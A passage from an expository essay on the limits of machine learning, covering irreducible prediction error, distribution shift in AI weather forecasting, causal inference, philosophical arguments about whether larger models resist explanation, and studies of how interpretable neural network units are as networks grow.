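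If learning error were negligible, unmeasured influences would account for about 80 per cent of the variation in grades. To find out what these might be, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the winning model had predicted 3.15. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother stopped it. This happened years after the last inputs were collected, so no survey at age nine could have recorded it. In other cases the survey covered the right subject but in too little detail. One girl described her relationship with her mother as "not very close". The two fought physically and her mother sometimes put her out of the house, but her answer was recorded in the same way as that of everyone else who chose that option.

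These stories make a high floor on prediction error plausible but do not measure it. Learning error could also be large, since the Challenge had only 2,121 training families and nearly 13,000 variables, and it provides no way to separate the two kinds of error.

Later work on the same study has not done much better. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-input model was 0.01. Height at age 15 was more predictable, with an $R^2$ of 0.62 against 0.33 for the single-input model, but a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine also reached 0.62.

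Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and consider it an open question how well large pretrained models would perform in this setting. Such models have made some progress elsewhere. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes how life2vec, a transformer trained on the records of six million Danes, found signals that predict mortality and other outcomes. Training such a model from scratch takes a large dataset, so LifeSentence starts from a pretrained language model and trains it further on survey histories written as text. In the Netherlands, Perdomo, Stroebl and colleagues, in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, trained a language model on text summaries of six million people's lives. It predicted who would have children more accurately than a simple demographic benchmark. But *Flattening Sociological Reasoning in LLMs in Life Outcome Inference* found that three reasoning models,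 tested on 1,949 of the Fragile Families children, pushed predictions of education at age 22 towards the most common categories and underestimated the extremes.

New measurements seem to help more. Cantrell and colleagues cite *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), which found that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register, largely because the survey had asked people about their intentions. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used short essays that children wrote at age 11. A language model turned the essays into usable numbers, but it could not have supplied the essays themselves. Together with genetic markers and teachers' assessments, the essays explained 38 per cent of the differences in how far the children later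 went in education. The outcomes and populations differ from those of the Challenge, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Features that stop accompanying the relevant one

A model can have every relevant variable and still fail when conditions change. Suppose a laboratory films pendulums of different lengths and happens to paint longer arms a darker red. Let $x_1$ be the length and $x_2$ the shade, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the quantity to predict is simply $y=x_1$. In the training films $x_2=x_1$, so every model

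$$\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2\qquad\text{with}\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

fits perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the smallest of these solutions, $w_1=w_2=\tfrac12$. If another laboratory paints its arms at random, the model's error is $(x_1-x_2)/2$, with a mean square of 0.5. A million more films from the first laboratory would change nothing, and neither would more parameters.

Prior knowledge solves this, because anyone who knows that paint does not affect a pendulum can leave out the colour. A little variety in the data also solves it. In this noise-free example, a single film of an arm with the wrong colour for its length would fix the weights at 1 and 0. Whether a model fails under changed conditions therefore depends on which cases its training data cover, and large datasets often cover more than people expect.

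### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers have tested this carefully in weather forecasting. The learned models that do well on ordinary scores train on about 40 years of weather, and the most dangerous storms may be stronger than any in that record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues recreated this situation with FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They removed from its training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This cut out a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times.

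They then tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The two versions trained on strong storms forecast their development fairly well. The version trained without them predicted pressure would barely fall below 980 hectopascals, but in the real storms it fell below 970. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet all three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

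The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because they draw their energy from a different process. The model did learn from strong hurricanes in other oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong hurricanes from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model predicted that unseen storms there would intensify, often to Category 5.

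Sun and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, so they did not show directly that a larger network would also fail. But a larger network trained on the same data would also have no examples of strong storms. Many functions give the same predictions for weak storms but different predictions for strong ones, so only the network's inductive bias would determine which function it learns.

A broader test by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, seemed to confirm the problem. It covered the cases in 2020 that broke a local record, including 162,751 for heat. ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat GraphCast and two other learned models on records for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if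 their predictions had a soft cap.

But a perfect model can produce the same pattern. In the example $Y=X+H$ with normal variables, the best possible prediction is $X$. When $Y$ turns out to be 4, $X$ averages 2, so the forecast is too low by 2 on average, and when $Y$ is 6, it is too low by 3. The shortfall grows in proportion to $Y$ because choosing cases by their outcome selects those in which the unpredictable part was large. GraphCast trains on squared error and so predicts an average of possible futures, whereas the physics-based forecast in this comparison is a single simulated future, which can be extreme. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also choosing cases in which the forecast itself broke a record, and the physics-based model still did better, but this test still compares a predicted average with a single simulated future.

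In October 2026, two teams compared ensembles, in which each system produces many possible futures. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records in 2022 lay above every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, a learned model. A routine statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble closed this gap, but the learned models kept their lead on scores that also penalise false alarms. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles and found that, as the margin by which records were broken increased, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

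These replies undermine the claim that learned models generally fail on local records. They do not overturn the hurricane experiment, because the training data may contain events similar to a local record from other places. A July temperature that is a record for London may be ordinary in Madrid. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction using a storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought an area average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, and the highest value there in the training data was 33. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS nevertheless predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and further tests suggested that the models had learned from those, which the paper calls translocation. The study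 found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. However, it did not run the decisive test of retraining the models without the similar storms.

Hurricane forecasting also shows that an error floor can be lower than it first appears. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best learned ensemble located storms better than the physics-based one in about 90 per cent of 41 cases from 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. One possible cause was the coarse input data, whose grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, since forecasters thought that a storm's strength depended heavily on finer-scale processes. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, kept the coarse inputs and added a second training target, an expert-curated database of nearly 5,000 past storms. Their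 model predicted storm strength better than a specialised high-resolution physics model. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with some 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. The coarse inputs therefore already contained much of the information needed, but the earlier models had lacked accurate examples of storm strength to learn from.

### Watching a system and changing it

Unlike hurricane forecasters, who do not try to change the storm, many users of models want to know what will happen if they act. Observational data may not be enough to determine this, even if unlimited and free of error.

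Suppose that biologists measure the activity of two genes, $A$ and $B$, in millions of undisturbed cells. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Two causal accounts fit:

$$\text{A drives B:}\quad B=0.8A+0.6\,\varepsilon\qquad\qquad\text{B drives A:}\quad A=0.8B+0.6\,\varepsilon'$$

In each account, the noise is independent of the gene that drives the other. Both accounts give the same joint distribution, so no amount of such data favours either, and any model trained on the data can only guess between them. A hidden third factor that drives both genes could also produce this distribution.

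The accounts give different predictions once someone intervenes. If the biologists find a cell in which $A$ happens to be at $-2$, the best prediction for $B$ is $-1.6$ under both. If they force $A$ down to $-2$, $B$ averages $-1.6$ if $A$ drives $B$, but 0 if $B$ drives $A$. In the usual notation, the accounts share the same $\mathbb{E}[B\mid A=-2]$ but differ in $\mathbb{E}[B\mid \mathrm{do}(A=-2)]$. Ten treated cells would be enough to distinguish them, because the average of ten independent cells is uncertain by at most about 0.3.

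Observation alone can sometimes reveal which of two genes drives the other. If their relation is linear, there are no hidden factors and the noise is not normally distributed, only the correct direction leaves noise that is independent of the driving gene. Measurements over time can also rule out causes that come after their supposed effects, though not a hidden common cause. But these methods depend on assuming a linear relation or the absence of hidden factors, and such assumptions are prior knowledge of the system. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, conclude that learning causal models usually also requires data from experiments that disturb the system.

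A general model can learn about interventions if its training data include them. Language models are trained on reports of experiments, and the linear method that did best at predicting untested genes used measurements from disturbed cells of another type. Climate scientists have fewer such data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that a climate projection has to describe how the Earth responds to influences nobody has yet observed, such as future concentrations of greenhouse gases. Researchers can't run that experiment on the Earth in advance, so they have to generate any training examples of it with models built on physical equations.

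## The argument that scaling limits explanation

Climate scientists who use physical equations to project a future atmosphere can also say why the atmosphere should respond that way. Several philosophers doubt that a large trained model could support the same kind of explanation. Their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Modellers who do not know a system's relevant features use generic inputs and many parameters.
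2. Nobody gives the internal parts of such a model a meaning in advance.
3. Explaining the system with a model requires parts whose meaning people grasp.
4. Giving the parts a meaning after training takes the very knowledge that the modellers lacked.

Therefore, replacing prior knowledge with parameters limits how far people can explain the system.

The network that starts from film of a pendulum has ten million weights, none of which stands for anything on its own. To explain why a longer arm swings more slowly, someone would have to find how the weights represent length and gravity, and a person who knows no mechanics would not know to look for either.

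A parallel argument concerns explaining the model itself. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that being able to reproduce a prediction is not enough to explain it. Anyone who has the weights can repeat every calculation, but a reader learns nothing useful from a list of the ten million multiplications behind one predicted angle. Someone still has to summarise the list, and the summary needs words for what the parts do.

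### What the network learned and how it learned it

Opacity is usually defined, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, as not knowing the elements of a process that matter. In the strong version that Ratti discusses, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person's nature prevents them from knowing all of these elements. Much of the disagreement below is about which elements matter.

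Stein and Raidl separate two things that people may not know about a network. The first is which patterns in the world its predictions rely on, such as whether it uses the angle of the pendulum's arm or the arm's shadow on the wall. The second is how training produced the network, including why one run succeeded and another stalled. Someone could discover that a neuron tracks the angle without learning how training produced it, or understand training in general without knowing which patterns this network uses.

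Stein and Raidl write about the opacity of training, which they trace to three properties. First, training is sensitive to how it starts. In one experiment they cite, changing only the spread of the random starting weights changed the test error by up to about 12 percentage points, and in another the spread determined whether training worked at all. Second, training contains feedback, because each step of gradient descent changes a weight by an amount that depends on the current values of all the others. Third, training is sensitive to the training data. The developers of a network can have the code, the data and every weight at every step, whereas a meteorologist can never measure the air exactly. Yet developers still find it hard to foresee how a given way of starting will turn out, and often choose one by trial and error.

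This limits how well the model can be explained, but it has little to do with scaling. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity with the formula $x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n)$. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.53, while 0.52 gives 0.996. That formula has only one parameter and is fully known. A network of ten neurons also has feedback and nonlinearity. The expert's two-parameter pendulum formula avoids the problem only because its squared error forms a simple bowl, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the same $a$ and $b$ from any start. The numbered argument is about what a network learned, and the opacity of training supports it only indirectly.

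### Whether missing knowledge calls for many parameters

People usually accept models with many parameters because accuracy is supposed to trade off against interpretability, with simple models being easier to read and complex ones predicting better. In the school example of Freiesleben and colleagues, a network predicted mathematics grades better than a straight line did, but it also used more attributes of each pupil, which may explain some or all of the improvement. The example doesn't compare the network with a linear model that uses all the same attributes, and people could still read that model's weights one by one.

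Accuracy and readability can also improve together. Putting $\sin\theta$ back into the pendulum's equation makes it accurate for large swings, and the equation then has a single parameter, $3g/2L$, with an obvious meaning.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She finds that simple models often predict about as well as deep networks on data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, and concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use the simple models.

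In 2018, for example, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network with 13,451 parameters to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Its AUC (the ranking score from the Higgs comparison) was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the standard stress criterion. The following year, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reached the same 0.85 with a two-parameter formula based on the distance from the earthquake and the fault's average slip.

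So premise 1, that missing knowledge leads to many parameters, describes a habit as much as a necessity. The premise is often wrong for tables of named measurements, as the success of linear methods on gene perturbations also suggests. It is much more plausible for raw inputs, since no short formula in pixel values gives a pendulum's angle, and the deep network clearly beat the shallow ones on raw collision measurements. Rudin's objection also relies on prior knowledge, because it assumes columns that somebody has already made meaningful. The two-parameter aftershock formula likewise came from people who knew that distance and slip were worth trying.

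### Parts that nobody has named

Modellers make a model elementwise representational by carefully choosing a few variables and removing or reinterpreting anything that has no counterpart in the phenomenon. They can then draw conclusions directly from the parameters. For instance, the slope of the line for the pupils' grades has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the model's assumptions hold, this interval also describes the uncertainty about how strongly the two grades are related.

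A single weight in the network cannot be interpreted on its own, because raising it may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Some training methods also discourage individual parts from taking on specific roles. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training so that the network cannot rely heavily on any of them. When parts do respond to something recognisable, they often respond to several unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image network that reacts to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees.

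Premise 2, that nobody assigns these parts a meaning in advance, is therefore close to true by definition. The exceptions are the inputs and outputs, which do have meanings. In the mixed model of a bioreactor, for example, the network's output is a growth rate because the engineers put it where the equations require a growth rate.

However, adding prior knowledge to a model does not always reveal what its internal quantities represent, even though the argument attributes this difficulty to missing knowledge. An equivariant network for molecules has exact knowledge of rotations built in, but its weights are as hard to interpret as those of an unconstrained network. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes AlphaFold as extremely difficult to interpret, although its designers built in knowledge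 of how proteins evolve. Prior knowledge makes a model's internal quantities interpretable when it enters as named quantities and the relations between them. A symmetry restricts which functions the network can compute but does not identify what its internal quantities represent. The effect of omitting prior knowledge on explanation therefore depends on which knowledge is omitted.

### When every part has a name and there are too many

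Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from model size alone. They argue that explaining something in molecular biology means showing how its parts work together to produce it. Their example is how some bacteria resist viruses. One enzyme cuts DNA wherever a certain sequence occurs, which destroys the virus. The cell's own DNA contains the same sequence, so a second enzyme protects it by attaching a chemical mark there. A biologist who understands this can work out that blocking the second enzyme would make the cell cut up its own DNA.

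Ratti and López-Rubio consider a model intelligible if biologists can use it to plan interventions and foresee the results. They draw on experiments by the psychologist Mary Hegarty on how people reason from diagrams of machines. People work out the motion of one component at a time, and their understanding of the earlier ones weakens as they add later ones. With hundreds of components, nobody can follow the effects of a change through the whole system. Machine learning models in biology tend to improve as they include more components, so Ratti and López-Rubio conclude that these models become less explanatory as they get better.

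Ratti and López-Rubio's case study is PARADIGM, a program that infers which molecular pathways a cancer patient's genetic changes have disrupted. Each node in its model is a known biological entity, such as a gene or a protein complex, and is activated, normal or deactivated. Each link is a known positive or negative influence taken from a curated database. PARADIGM therefore already has prior knowledge of what the parts of its model represent. If they are right that nobody can turn the model into an explanation, the cause is something other than a lack of such knowledge, so supplying it would not solve the problem.

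But people don't always need to follow every part at once. Temperature and pressure explain a good deal about a gas, even though nobody tracks its molecules. Sarkar makes the same point with the equations for fluid flow, which ignore the fluid's particles. Ratti and López-Rubio mention that some biologists study the overall shape of a gene network instead of individual genes, and leave open whether that explains anything mechanistically. They also allow that the number of components people can handle is an empirical matter and that simulations may raise it. So a large number of parts is an obstacle only if nobody can find groups of parts that behave simply together. Whether such groups exist depends on the system and the model.

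Physicists have a formal measure of explanatory depth that also penalizes extra parameters. In *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, Azhar and Loeb (2020) treat an explanation as a model together with parameter values that yield what people observe. The explanation is deeper if a wider range of values would have yielded much the same observation. On this measure, cosmic inflation, a period of very rapid early expansion, explains the flatness of space more deeply than the big-bang model of the early 1970s did. Adding a parameter generally lowers the depth because the measure counts every parameter. In a simplified case where an observation requires each parameter to lie in one particular half of its allowed range, half of the possibilities work with one parameter, a quarter with two, and about one in a thousand with ten.

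That reasoning applies poorly to neural networks, although it would imply that a model with ten million weights has no depth. In an overparameterised network, countless settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and many weights can change with hardly any effect on the output, which is the opposite of fine-tuning. Azhar and Loeb designed their measure for physical models, in which the parameters already play a part in the explanation, so it cannot establish whether a network's weights do.

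Sarkar gives a simpler reason to expect larger models to be harder to explain. An explanation translates a calculation into terms that a person can use, and people can take in only so much detail. As models grow, explanations must therefore compress more and lose more information. Twenty facts about a model with a million parameters amount to one fact for every 50,000 parameters, compared with one for every 50 million in a model with a billion.

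The ratio overstates the problem because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much there is to explain. If ten million weights together compute a pendulum's angle, saying so describes nearly all that they do. Researchers have to measure how quickly explanations get worse as models grow.

### Whether an explanation needs meaningful parts

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, rejects premise 3, that explaining a system requires parts whose meaning people grasp. Sullivan argues that the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

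The argument begins with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling built in 1971 to study segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. This happens whether someone runs the model on a computer or by hand, and whatever order the coins move in. For years the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. It began to explain actual neighbourhoods when researchers found some evidence that people do move for such reasons. That evidence came from studying people, not from looking more closely at the model.

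Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that recognises melanoma from photographs can add to doctors' understanding, because medicine has already established how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
- Deep Patient, which learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 diseases, is a middle case. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it so routinely that having had the test says little. This suggests that it partly tracks what doctors do, rather than what causes disease.
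- A third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, and given five pictures of each man it was right 91 per cent of the time when comparing a gay man with a straight one. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But grooming and the conventions of profile pictures could explain much of the result, so the link to the theory is very weak.

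The comparison makes a good case that evidence about a model's link to the world matters. It does not show that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Showing that would require comparing two models with equally good links to the world, one readable and one opaque.

Critics of Sullivan have also attacked the analogy with the checkerboard. Schelling's rule fits in a sentence, and people can reason with it even if they have never seen the code. Nobody has stated such a short rule for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its developers know the correct answers for tens of thousands of pictures, but there are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. For most of these, they can learn the network's output only by running it.

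The critics' best point is that link uncertainty and opacity are hard to separate. To show that Deep Patient tracks disease and not doctors' habits, researchers have to find out which patterns in the records it uses, and that is a question about its inner workings. Sullivan is right that outside evidence is indispensable, but researchers often have to make the model less opaque before they can gather it, except in fields with as much prior knowledge as dermatology.

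Freiesleben and colleagues offer a different way around premise 3. They accept that single weights stand for nothing and argue that the whole model can still represent the phenomenon, which they call holistic representation. Suppose the network $\hat m$ has learned the best possible prediction of each pupil's mathematics grade $Y$ from all the recorded attributes $X$. Averaging its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade $x_p$ then gives

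$$\mathbb E\big[\hat m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\big]=\mathbb E\big[Y\mid X_p=x_p\big]$$

The right-hand side is a fact about pupils, the average mathematics grade of those with a given Portuguese grade. Obtaining it requires interpreting only the network's inputs and output, not its weights. With one attribute, someone could average the recorded grades without a network. The network becomes useful for questions about several attributes at once, when few pupils share the same combination.

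Such answers describe associations. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, these associations do not show what would happen if a school improved its Portuguese lessons. The answers also depend on meaningful inputs. The same calculation on a film would give the average angle for a given brightness of pixel 4,017, which explains nothing. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as it stands, because meaningful inputs and outputs are enough to learn how one quantity is associated with another. It does hold for mechanistic explanation in Ratti and López-Rubio's sense. Such an explanation by definition shows how the parts of a system work together, so a model has to represent those parts in a way that people can follow.

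### Giving the parts a meaning afterwards

Gambhir and colleagues' definitions support premise 4, that naming a model's parts after training requires the knowledge that was missing. They define "interpretability" as the ability to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and "explainability" as the ability to connect that understanding to what a field already knows. A physicist may know which patterns a layer of an image network responds to without knowing what those patterns correspond to in a galaxy. Connecting the two requires knowledge of physics, which the network does not contain in a form people can read.

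But the premise does not distinguish between having a concept without knowing that it is relevant and not having the concept at all.

The aftershock network is an example of unknown relevance. DeVries and colleagues compared its forecasts with quantities that engineers and geologists already use to describe stress. Three of these each accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the forecasts, including the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to judge when metal will give way. The criterion was already available, but earthquake scientists had not used it to forecast aftershocks before the network drew attention to its relevance. Premise 4 is false in such cases, because recognising a known quantity takes less knowledge than picking it out in advance.

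In a case from mathematics, people formed a new concept. In 2021 mathematicians working with Google DeepMind wanted to know whether two very different descriptions of knots, one algebraic and one geometric, were related. They trained a network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from geometric measurements of each knot. It was right 78 per cent of the time, far too often for chance. The team checked which measurements affected its answers most and narrowed the list to three. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess failed on specially constructed knots, so they revised it and proved the new version.

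Some philosophers conclude from such cases that discovery does not require transparency. Nobody needed to know how the network worked, because the proof does not depend on the network. This conclusion is consistent with Gambhir and colleagues' claim that a genuine discovery must be both interpretable and explainable, since they mean the finding that scientists finally announce. The knot theorem meets that standard even though the network does not.

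Both examples are favourable cases because the inputs were named measurements, so once a network showed that some of them mattered, people knew what those inputs were. Scientists had supplied the candidates and training helped to select among them, much as with the microarray. Premise 4 is stronger, at least for a time, if the input is raw and the network has found something for which nobody has a concept. New concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday spent about two decades working out the idea of magnetic lines of force. Humphreys's definition allows for this, because what is opaque to physicists at one time need not be opaque to them later.

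Only one of the four premises, the one about unassigned meanings, is secure in general. Whether a problem needs many parameters and whether people can name the parts later are empirical questions, and the answers differ between fields. Whether the parts need to be meaningful depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. The argument is strongest for mechanistic explanations of systems that modellers observe only through raw data and have no suitable concepts for. It gives no reason to think that size alone makes a model impossible to explain.

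### Where predictions are enough, and where engineers need more

The limit also matters only to people who need an explanation. Ratti returns to the argument about mechanisms and restricts it to explanatory aims. Doctors also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and they can check a proposed sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model arrived at it. Gambhir and colleagues similarly accept black boxes as surrogates, which are fast copies of slow simulations, because scientists can compare a surrogate with the original simulation, which supplies the physics.

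Sarkar adds that most uses of technology are mundane. People rarely want to know why a search engine suggested a word, and reading the reason would take more effort than it is worth. Sarkar also argues that explanations can leave out a great deal of detail and still be useful, since people accept very incomplete explanations from one another. For example, an employee can explain being late by saying that the bus did not come, and no one expects a description of the employee's neural activity.

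Ratti sees a risk that the tools will change what scientists aim for. Biologists who adopt models that classify well but offer little explanation may come to value prediction over understanding mechanisms, without deciding to. The limit on explanation would then matter less to them, partly because they had stopped looking for explanations.

Engineers who certify safety-critical systems cannot lower their aims in this way. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Weather forecasters can check every forecast against the next day's weather, but the record for rare disasters is always too short, so engineers also need reasons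 to expect that the system will work.

For ordinary aircraft software, those reasons come from tracing. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such software, developers of critical functions link each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and use tests to check that no code is left without a purpose. A neural network passes this check too easily, because its code is a short loop of multiplications and additions that a few tests exercise completely. The weights determine its behaviour, and none of them can be traced to a requirement, which makes premise 2 a practical problem.

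In guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency dealt with the problem by asking for different evidence. Developers must justify the training data, the training process and the range of conditions the model will operate in, and give users and investigators explanations suited to their tasks. The agency accepts that developers may not be able to explain a model's inner workings as fully as they should, but they must then reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the model and keeping a conventional backup. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, not fully autonomous ones.

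The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a comparable requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Neither text requires every parameter to have a meaning, or the model to explain the physical system. An engineer can meet such requirements by knowing what a model relies on and when it is likely to fail. This is more than a good test score shows, but less than a scientist needs to explain a mechanism.

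## Whether larger networks are harder to interpret

Sarkar expects explanations to get worse as models grow, because people can take in only a limited amount of detail. Researchers can test this by enlarging a network while keeping the task the same, then checking whether people understand its parts less well.

A larger network could be harder to understand for several reasons, which people often confuse. It has more parts, and studying them takes more work or automation. Each part may also mix several unrelated meanings, like the unit that reacts to cats, cars and bees, in which case researchers need a better way to divide up the network. Or a part may respond to a single thing that people have no concept for, and understanding it may have to wait for new science.

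### How researchers measure interpretability

One test measures how well people can predict what activates a unit (a neuron, or a group of neurons that apply the same weights across an image). Participants see nine pictures that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new pictures activates it more, so random guessing is right half the time.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short description of what a neuron in a language model responds to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description's score measures how well those predictions match the real activations. A description can score well even when it is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating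 sparse autoencoders*, mention a feature that is active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a description that covers every use of "stop" still scores well.

Neither test measures how units work together. To measure this, researchers look for a circuit, the part of a network that performs one task. They freeze as many neurons as they can at their average activation while keeping the error on the task below a set limit, then count the connections that remain. A circuit with fewer connections is usually easier to understand, although even a small one can be baffling.

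### Image networks of different sizes

The best-known study of size, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used the picture-choosing test to compare nine networks that classify photographs. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units, and neither more parameters nor more data made the units easier to interpret. People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and the newest designs scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

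Even the 80 per cent overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the two new pictures were among those that activate a unit most and least in the whole collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem that matters more for comparing networks. They repeated the test on two of the nine, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have done no better than guessing, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out the picture that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original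 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and more than 26 above it for ViT-B/32, so their order reverses. On this evidence, the claim that newer networks are less interpretable than older ones is shaky.

Colin and colleagues designed a test in which participants study examples of a feature and then click where they expect to find it in a new picture, so they have no wrong option to rule out. A score of 50 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Other participants describe features in their own words, and a program measures how similar independent descriptions of the same feature are.

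| Network | Learned from | Clicking score | Agreement of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only two networks that differ in size but had the same kind of training. ViT-B is twice as wide, with about four times as many parameters, and people understood its features somewhat better. The other four networks are about as large as ViT-B, and all scored lower. One pair of networks is weak evidence about size, but among these networks the kind of training mattered at least as much. People did best with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas of a picture. They also judged their own understanding poorly, feeling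 most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both scores in the table.

A much larger survey, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. It replaced the participants in the picture-choosing test with a program that judges how similar pictures look. The program's average scores for the original networks had a correlation of 0.98 with the human averages.

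This trend does not isolate the effect of size, because accurate networks often have both more parameters and more training data. Interpretability also fell as accuracy rose during training, when the number of parameters stays the same, so size cannot be the whole cause. The program also copies a test with uneven baselines, which could distort the ranking of networks. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and interpretability, but with six networks they could have detected only a very strong one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used different automatic measures. Vision transformers usually scored low on them. Smaller and weaker convolutional networks did too, which is the opposite of what one would expect if size reduced interpretability.

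Early results for language models looked worse. Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more. According to OpenAI's summary, the method did poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. But scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. A low score may therefore be due as much to the limits of the model writing the description as to the neuron being hard to explain.

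### Three features in two units

The leading explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has only two units for cats, cars and bees. It can represent each feature by a different combination of activations:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bee | −0.5 | −0.87 |

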